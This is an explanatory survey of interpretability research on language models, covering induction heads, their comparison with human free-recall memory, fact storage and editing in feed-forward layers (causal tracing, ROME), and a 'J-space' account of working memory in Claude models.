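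where $a(p \to q)$ is the attention weight from position $p$ to position $q$. A head scores 1 if it always puts all its weight on the right token. Copying means that the head's output favours the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues add up all the increases that the head causes in the scores of possible next tokens, take the share that goes to the attended token, and rescale it to run from −1 to 1. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for using prefix matching alone, because nearly all heads do some copying. Random tokens ensure that familiar word pairs can't inflate the scores, but they also mean that a high score shows little about what a head does in ordinary text.

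### The sudden appearance of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. They measured this ability by comparing the loss, or prediction error, at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. They studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, saving copies of each during training.

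Every ordinary model with more than one layer gained the ability abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, a model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". Induction heads should cause this mistake, because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

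One-layer models, which cannot build the circuit, never made the jump. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include some of the previous token's key, which removes the need for a previous-token head. One-layer models then made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier than before.

Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, in models with at most six layers. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward layers, the ablations showed that induction heads contribute, but only suggested that they contribute most of the effect. They ran no ablations on the larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each, so the evidence there is mainly correlational. They also noted that the window may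 instead be when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one of the results.

They did find induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy text literally. One had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and also aligned a sentence with its French and German translations. Another labelled phrases such as "March fish" (a month followed by an animal) by attending to earlier phrases of the same kind. It put about 65% of its attention on correct positions.

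### Which heads carry in-context learning

"In-context learning" more often means doing a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, or few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that induction heads contribute little to it in larger models. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head's score.

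Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, few heads were in the top 2% on both induction and function-vector scores, and in seven models none were. But induction heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on function-vector score, and function-vector heads ranked similarly on induction score. Removing the top induction heads therefore removes some function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the best function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the best induction heads still reduced it severely. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank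 as models grew.

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) reported that in OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, the heads that mattered for few-shot learning had higher prefix-matching scores than those that mattered without examples. This correlation may come partly from the overlap that Yin and Steinhardt controlled for.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same order in models trained differently. According to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the heads that retrieve answers from examples are themselves induction heads, but match on the class of an item instead of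 the exact token. Such heads might score poorly on random tokens, so part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an induction head. For heads that match exact tokens, the ablations support a narrower role than Olsson and colleagues proposed. That role, retrieving what came next in an earlier passage, is closer to recall than to learning a task.

### How people recall a list

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words one at a time and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was near it in the list, with some preference for words that came later. According to Bajaj and colleagues, the typical order of preference is the next word, the previous word, the word two places ahead, the word two places back, and so on.

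The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, explains this by supposing that people store each word together with a slowly drifting context. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compared this model with induction heads. After word $i$ the context is

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\mathrm{IN}},$$

where $t_i^{\mathrm{IN}}$ is the word's contribution, $\beta$ sets how fast the context drifts, and $\rho$ keeps the vector's length at one. In the simplest case a word contributes its own vector, $f_i$, so the context is a fading record of recent words. During study, CMR links each word to the context just before it, $t_{i-1}$, so that the word can retrieve the context and the context can retrieve the word.

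Suppose that a person has just recalled word $j$. The word brings back a mixture of its own vector and its old context,

$$t^{\mathrm{IN}} = (1-\gamma)\, f_j + \gamma\, t_{j-1},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the proportions. This updates the current context, which CMR then compares with the context stored for every word on the list. The better the match, the more likely the person is to recall that word next. Because context drifts slowly, $t_{j-1}$ resembles the contexts on both sides and favours neighbours in both directions. The vector $f_j$ entered the context only after word $j$ appeared, so it favours later words.

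If $\beta = 0.7$, $\gamma = 0.8$ and the retrieved mixture completely replaces the current context, the matches for words other than $j$ follow the human order of preference: 0.71 for the next word, 0.57 for the previous one, 0.51 for two places ahead, 0.41 for two places back and 0.36 for three ahead.

CMR has nearly the same structure as the version of the induction circuit that appears in GPT-2. The step in which a word retrieves its old context corresponds to the earlier head, which finds the first A and copies its position. The step in which the context retrieves a word corresponds to the induction head. The main difference is that a transformer assigns positions to all its tokens at once, while CMR builds its context word by word. If $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the context contains only the latest word and CMR repeats the list in perfect order, as an ideal induction head would. Real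 heads resemble human memory more closely than this if they also favour neighbours other than the next word.

### Fitting attention heads to the model

Ji-An and colleagues gave language models a list of 100 common words twice, in the same random order. For each word in the second copy, they recorded a head's raw attention scores for the same word in the first copy and for words up to five places on either side. They then fitted CMR to the average score at each distance. The CMR distance measures how poorly the model fits, as the mean squared error scaled by the variance of the scores.

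They did this for 12 models, including GPT-2, Pythia models, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. For the strongest induction heads, the average CMR distance was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with 0.97 to 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. Heads that fitted well were most common in the middle and later layers, and their drift rates were in a similar range to those fitted to human recall. In Pythia models, these rates rose during the part of training when loss fell fastest.

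The fit is good, but it is not specific to induction heads. CMR also fitted a head that attends mainly to earlier copies of the current token, which researchers do not usually count as an induction head. The resemblance is also in the raw attention scores, whereas a head copies information according to its attention weights, which depend exponentially on those scores. Lowering a score by 3 cuts its weight to about a twentieth, relative to the others. Scores that fall off gradually, as in human recall, can therefore make the head copy mostly from a few positions.

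Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models use these heads by ablating the 10% of heads that fitted CMR best and measuring the loss on 2,000 ordinary texts. In most models, this reduced the advantage in predicting later tokens over earlier ones more than ablating the same number of random heads did. The result shows that the heads matter, but not that their human-like preference for neighbours does. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that other heads may have compensated for the missing ones.

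### Later tests

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch to test whether the preference for neighbours also appears in a model's predictions. In models trained on Wikipedia text, attention in the relevant heads declined gradually over the words after the match, by a factor of about 2.7 every three tokens, but not over the words before it. The models' predictions continued the list in order, and ablating the induction heads removed this tendency.

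Bajaj and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of four larger models, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model read 500 random words and then a repeat of one from the middle, and they averaged its predictions over 5,000 shuffled lists. In five of the eight models, the probability rose sharply for the word that had come next after the repeated word in the list, but not for other close neighbours. The base version of Mistral favoured repeating the same word, and both Llama models had almost no preference. The post-trained Qwen gave the word that had come next a probability of 0.018% with 100 induction heads removed, compared with 0.59% with 100 random heads removed.

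Llama did much better when the prompt made the task clear. After ten worked examples, its post-trained version reproduced lists of 14 letters in order, moving to the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Removing 100 heads of either kind made performance collapse, so the effect was specific to induction heads only in the smaller ablation. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably. These experiments are good evidence that models use induction heads for ordered recall, but this recall lacks the spread over neighbouring items that CMR was meant to explain in people.

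The structural similarity may also be less distinctive than it first appears. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (2025) reports that recurrent translation networks with attention also correspond to CMR, and can match context-based memory models in fitting human recall. Perhaps many systems that retrieve items from a sequence develop a similar structure.

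Behavioural comparisons with people are mixed. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), a model recognised words from 12-word lists equally well at every position, and its recall was nearly perfect. People in free recall usually remember the beginning and end of a list best. But like people, the model also wrongly recognised a word that was related to those on the list. With longer texts, models often do retrieve the beginning and end better than the middle, which *Beyond Semantics* (2025) likens to the human pattern. As with Centaur, similar behaviour does not show that the causes are the same.

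### A context window is not an episodic memory

The context window is the stretch of text that a model can process at once. An ordinary transformer keeps the keys and values for every earlier token in the window exactly as it first computed them, and a head with access to the whole window can read a token from ten thousand places back as directly as one from ten. Human memories are incomplete and often change. Ji-An and colleagues point out that a drift rate below one helps people because their storage and retrieval are noisy. If someone has stored the next word badly, the context can still help them recall the words around it. A transformer needs this much less, which may be why its predictions peak so sharply at a single word. It can still fail to retrieve something from the middle of a long text, even though the stored keys and values are unchanged.

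An induction head also retrieves far less than a person does. Someone who remembers a dinner can usually say roughly when and where it took place, and remembers having been there. The head retrieves information about a token, and nothing in the circuit represents the earlier passage as an event in the model's own past.

The human brain also consolidates memories, stabilising them after the event and gradually integrating them into its lasting knowledge. Ji-An and colleagues speculate that attention layers correspond to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for forming new memories, and feed-forward layers to the cortex. Even if they are right, a transformer in ordinary use has no process that moves information from one to the other. Its weights, which hold the facts it learned in training, stay fixed however often it reads a text. The keys and values are discarded when the context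 ends, so a model that reads the same list the next day has no trace of having seen it. Assistants can usually refer to last week's conversation because software has saved some of the text outside the network and put it back into the context, where induction heads can operate on it like any other text.

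## Storing facts: feed-forward layers and semantic memory

A language model can complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle" even if nothing earlier in the text mentions the tower. An induction head cannot supply that answer because it has nothing to copy, so the information has to come from the weights. Researchers have mostly looked for it in the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. The psychological counterpart is semantic memory, a person's general knowledge of the world, such as knowing that Paris is in France without remembering when one learned it.

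### Feed-forward layers as key-value stores

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that a feed-forward layer works like a look-up table. Leaving out constants, its output is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where $x$ is the vector at the present token and $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. The first weight matrix supplies the keys $k_i$ and the second supplies the values $v_i$, which are unrelated to the keys and values in an attention head. The better $x$ matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer writes into the residual stream.

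Any layer of this design fits the formula, even an untrained one, so the fit alone is no better evidence of memory than the name "memory cell" was. The evidence comes from what the keys respond to. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one for every key, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the passages. In the lower layers, the passages often shared only a last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television series. The shared topics are better evidence of learning, because Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks often respond to single tokens too.

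To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top token matched the next token in the passage that best fit the key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in higher layers, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. For example, one value ranked "each" first, and its key responded to passages such as "when bees and wasps resemble". A typical input activates hundreds of keys in every layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it. Each layer's output therefore blends many values, and much of what the layers store is knowledge of how phrases continue. These results don't settle whether they also store facts, such as those about the Space Needle.

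### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, addressed that question with causal tracing, which takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in" and the researchers store every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
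3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one activation back to its clean value.

The effect of an activation $h$ is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the right answer $o$:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}(o) - P_*(o),$$

where the asterisk marks the corrupted input.

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, or nearly half of the loss, though an appendix gives a figure equivalent to about 6.5. Restoring activations at the end of the sentence also helped, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. The effect at the subject's last token is more informative because,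 in a sentence that begins with its subject, the model has not yet processed "is in" at that point. It must therefore be retrieving properties of the tower before the text indicates which one is needed.

Most of the effect at this position came from feed-forward layers. Restoring the output of ten consecutive feed-forward layers, centred on layer 17, recovered 6.6 points, whereas restoring attention output at the same token recovered 1.6. Restoring only one feed-forward layer's output did almost nothing, which suggests that the information builds up over several layers. When Meng and colleagues restored an early activation but held the later feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, the early activation lost its effect. Holding attention outputs in the same way made no comparable difference. The pattern has exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", for which the decisive token was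 "Windows".

### Rewriting a single fact

Tracing concerns activations, so Meng and colleagues also tried to change a fact in the weights, using a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. They treated the whole pattern of activity in a layer's hidden units as one key $k$, instead of giving each unit its own key. The layer's second weight matrix $W$ then retrieves the value $Wk$. To make a chosen key $k_*$ retrieve a new value $v_*$ while disturbing other keys as little as possible, ROME replaces $W$ with

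$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Here $C$ is the covariance of keys in ordinary text, which steers the change away from directions that other keys use heavily.

In two dimensions, let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, and suppose that the key $(1,0)$ should retrieve $(0,1)$. At present it retrieves $(1,0)$, so $\Lambda = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$, and

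$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and leaves the input $(0,1)$ unchanged. But the edit also changes the output for keys that overlap with the edited one. For example, the input $(0.6, 0.8)$ used to retrieve itself and now retrieves $(0, 1.4)$.

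In a real model, $k_*$ is the average hidden activity at the subject's last token after 50 short random openings. An optimiser finds a $v_*$ that makes the model predict, say, "Paris" after "The Space Needle is in", with a penalty for changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of tests with reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the original answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of tests, compared with 78.1% before editing. After ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts weights by further training on the new fact, that figure was only 40.4%. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote of his work with the physician Joseph Lister, but it still described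 the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy.

Edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they had understood where and how the model stores facts.

### From the subject to the answer

If the model retrieves many properties of the subject at once, it still has to select the one that completes the sentence. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) shows how this happens in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by".

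First, the early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to its vector. By layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the vector at the end of "Iron Man" gave high rankings to words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". At the peak, close to half of the 50 top-ranked words for a subject were associated with it on Wikipedia. Cancelling the early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

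Next, attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token. Geva and colleagues showed the order of these steps by blocking attention from the last token to other parts of the sentence, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and the critical layers came later.

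Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute. In 68.2% of queries, the model's eventual answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's output. The same word ranked about 1,000th on average in the enriched subject vector, so the heads did more than pass on a finished answer. In 30.2% of GPT-2 XL's extractions, a head's own weights linked the subject to the attribute. Some heads held hundreds of these links, so the model stores facts in attention heads as well as in feed-forward layers.

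### Locating a fact and editing it

If a fact is stored where tracing locates it, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. They traced each fact, then edited it with ROME at each of nine layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the maximum possible increase.

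Tracing results were almost useless for predicting edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between them was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But measures based on paraphrases and similar subjects led to the same conclusion, as did attempts to erase or strengthen facts. Even in the variant most like tracing, where the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy input, adding the tracing results explained only about 3 percentage points more of the variation.

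Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared facts one by one, so both results can be true. The middle layers are good places to edit in general, but tracing an individual fact doesn't help to choose among them. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough edit in one can override what the others contribute. Tracing would then show where information is during normal operation, which may differ from where an edit can change it.

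This explanation weakens the argument from editing but not the argument from tracing. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example in which the best possible edits at random locations changed behaviour as effectively as retraining the full model. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. They edited activations instead of weights, but the same objection applies to ROME. The better evidence for storage in feed-forward layers comes from tracing and from cancelling layers, neither of which puts new information into the model.

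### Where current models keep facts

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer another explanation of the mismatch, based on experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They asked which layers must process the subject for the model to answer correctly. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's name through a few chosen layers and filled in the skipped layers with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process her name.

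On average across 2,000 facts per model, the subject was ready after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. This nearly always took several layers, and 33.1% of the paths in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For about four facts in five, the search also found a second sufficient set of layers, usually deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works if it changes any necessary stage of this process, whether or not the fact is stored there. It remains unclear whether the models ever use the second set without intervention. The method also tests whole layers, so it can't separate feed-forward storage from the effects of attention.

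Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, separated the effects of attention and feed-forward layers in 17 models. GPT and Llama models mostly followed the earlier pattern, but in models based on Qwen, restoring early attention had a larger effect than restoring feed-forward output. Choe and colleagues infer that Qwen stores many facts in attention. Their other tests were less clear. Holding the most important feed-forward layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B at its corrupted values removed 83.6% of the tracing effect, while doing the same to the most important attention layer removed only 8.3%. But early attention mattered when they blocked outputs completely, possibly because it gathers the separate tokens of a name into the name's last token. Blocking it could stop the model from identifying the subject, even if the facts about the subject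 are stored elsewhere.

The feed-forward result also extends beyond ordinary language models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces facts to early and middle feed-forward layers in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) finds the largest feed-forward effect in the middle layers of the text model that processes spoken questions. The evidence suggests that these layers help supply facts about a subject, but it does not support the idea that each fact is stored in one place.

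### Edits under realistic tests

ROME's near-perfect scores come from tests that were easier than ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-2-7b-chat to correct its wrong answers, then let it answer freely. Six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. A refined version of ROME reached 58.5%.

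Earlier tests had often fed the model the correct answer token by token and ignored anything it wrote beyond the length of that answer, which hid a common fault. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. In one comparison on Llama-3-8b, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when Yang and colleagues let the model write until it stopped on its own.

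ROME did far worse after 1,000 successive edits. It answered about 0.1% of the edited questions correctly in each of three models and scored at most 2.8% on keeping unrelated answers intact. Its edits therefore stop being selective when repeated this many times. The two-dimensional matrix shows one way this can happen. Suppose a second edit makes the overlapping key $(0.6, 0.8)$ retrieve $(1,0)$. The first key, $(1,0)$, now retrieves $(0.6, 0.16)$ instead of the $(0,1)$ set by the first edit. Keys also overlap in real layers, which have thousands of dimensions.

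An edited model may give the intended answer even if its stored knowledge hasn't changed. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that the usual tests lack negative cases, where the new answer would be wrong, so an edit can pass through a shortcut. For instance, an edit that made "Paris" more likely after any mention of the Space Needle would pass a test that only asked where the tower is.

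### Comparison with semantic memory

The facts in a model's weights resemble semantic memory in some basic respects. They are available in any context, and the model can use them without retrieving the occasion on which it learned them. When the model recognises a subject, many related properties also become available at once, much as thinking of a person brings associated facts to mind.

In people, however, facts are connected to what they imply. Someone who came to believe that the Space Needle was in Paris would usually stop naming it as a landmark of Seattle. Editing a fact in a model often doesn't change what the model says about its implications. Meng and colleagues report that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit. A simple explanation, based on their method, is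 that the edit takes effect when the model reads the tower's name, but in the second sentence the model has to produce that name without having read it.

Other implications require combining facts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes tests in which researchers edit a model to change its answer to who the musician Prince's sibling is. The model should then give the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does. It should also name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which requires first identifying the founder as Prince. Passing these tests would be better evidence of connected knowledge than rephrasing the edited sentence.

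But a failed edit is only indirect evidence about facts that a model learned in training. Ordinary text states a fact in both directions and mentions many of its consequences, so training can store each of them separately. ROME changes one association and leaves the rest unchanged. The original model may therefore give consistent answers about the Space Needle because it learned all of them in training, while the edited model contradicts itself because ROME changed only one. People can often work out consequences that nobody has told them, and feed-forward storage alone does not explain how a model would do that.

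## Working memory: the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider and keep that result available while it retrieves the number of legs, even though "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. People hold such intermediate results in a small store called working memory. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a set of representations with a similar role in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. They call this set the J-space and compare it with the global workspace, a shared store that one influential theory of the brain puts at the centre of conscious thought.

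*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate assessments of the work, written at Anthropic's invitation. One is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Another is by Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. The third is by Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind.

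### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Some recognise faces, while others parse sentences or keep the body upright, all without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to every processor at once. The person can then talk about it, reason with it or use it in an unfamiliar task. Block called this availability access consciousness, and the theory explains it by how the brain is organised.

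Dehaene and Naccache worked out a neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which neurons with long connections amplify one representation, sustain it and spread it across the cortex. They expect information to enter the workspace abruptly, a process they call ignition. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus strong enough to notice, brain activity jumps to an intense, widespread state, whereas a slightly weaker stimulus causes only local activity that soon fades. They also expect a bottleneck because the workspace can hold very little, so people concentrating on one thing may fail to notice another, or notice it a few hundred milliseconds late. On their account, working memory also requires the workspace, because it involves keeping something actively in mind over a delay.

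### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put the contents of the workspace into words, so Gurnee and colleagues searched for representations that make a model more likely to say particular words, whether or not it says them. Their method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), measures how a tiny change to an activation in a middle layer would change the model's final activations. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for each pairing of a number in the middle-layer activation vector with a number in the final one.

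A Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that text happens to require. Averaging over many texts leaves mainly the general tendency:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ is the position of the change, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Including later positions lets the lens detect words that the model may say later. The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, though ten texts were enough to outperform older methods. Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the second-to-last layer because the last one sometimes added noise.

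To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where "norm" is a rescaling step. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, which serves as a concept vector for one token.

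An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the middle layer, as if that layer represented words in the same way as the last one. Suppose that an activation is $(1,2)$, and that $W_U$ gives "spider" the weights $(1,0)$ and "ant" the weights $(0,1)$. Leaving out the rescaling, the logit lens scores "spider" 1 and "ant" 2. But if the layers in between exchange the two numbers, then

$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

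and the J-lens scores "spider" 2 and "ant" 1, which matches what the model is disposed to say.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of task with a known intermediate step. The J-lens found the step more reliably than the logit lens in all six, though the margin was small for multi-step factual questions. On one question whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the network. The tuned lens, which researchers train to predict the model's output from each layer, already showed "red" 38% of the way through and pushed "Mars" down the ranking. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate step disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

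Nanda offers an explanation for why a method based on output words can reveal steps the model never says. Models retrieve many properties of a subject at once, such as "basketball" for "Michael Jordan". Many later components might use the concept of basketball, so it is efficient for them to share one direction for it. Saying the word is one of those uses, so a method that looks for directions leading to the word "basketball" should find one close to the shared direction.

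### From the lens to the J-space

Claude's vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation at all. To pick out a meaningful part, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time and no negative amounts. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the J-lens vectors at a layer, the J-space is

$$\mathcal{J}_k = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_i a_i v_i \;:\; a_i \ge 0,\ \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_i \text{ are non-zero}\Big\},$$

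with $k$ usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and everything left over counts as outside. In the two-number example, the J-lens vectors are $(0,1)$ for "spider" and $(1,0)$ for "ant". With $k=1$, the J-space part of $(1,2)$ is $(0,2)$, or "spider" with a strength of 2.

The main intervention is a swap, which exchanges the strengths of two J-lens vectors and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, strengths of $(1,2)$ become $(2,1)$. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer. After they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

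The researchers then tested whether other representations of a concept worked as well. For each concept, they took the model's average activation after the request "Tell me about" that concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the resulting vector into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. But when both parts had the same strength, swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for pure J-lens vectors. The remainder had no effect once the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, so its small influence came from reintroducing the concept into the J-space.

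This is good evidence that the J-space controls what the model reports, but the lens selects for vectors that do this. Their role in reasoning as well was less predictable.

### Intermediate steps

In the question about the web-spinning animal, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the intermediate step with another item of the same kind. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

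Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the depth. If the "spider" vector simply contained some of the vector for "8", so that swapping it replaced the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. The researchers also built a concept vector for each intermediate step without using the lens, from other questions that implied the same concept. Its J-space part accounted for 10–15% of the variance but redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions. The remainder redirected it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed.

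In longer calculations, the result of each step appears in order. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the later part of the network, 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking first, then 42 about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model depended on these values at the same depths.

The J-space can also hold a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" in its J-space before writing the second line, "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing "fight" with "light" there changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model had used the planned ending to choose that word.

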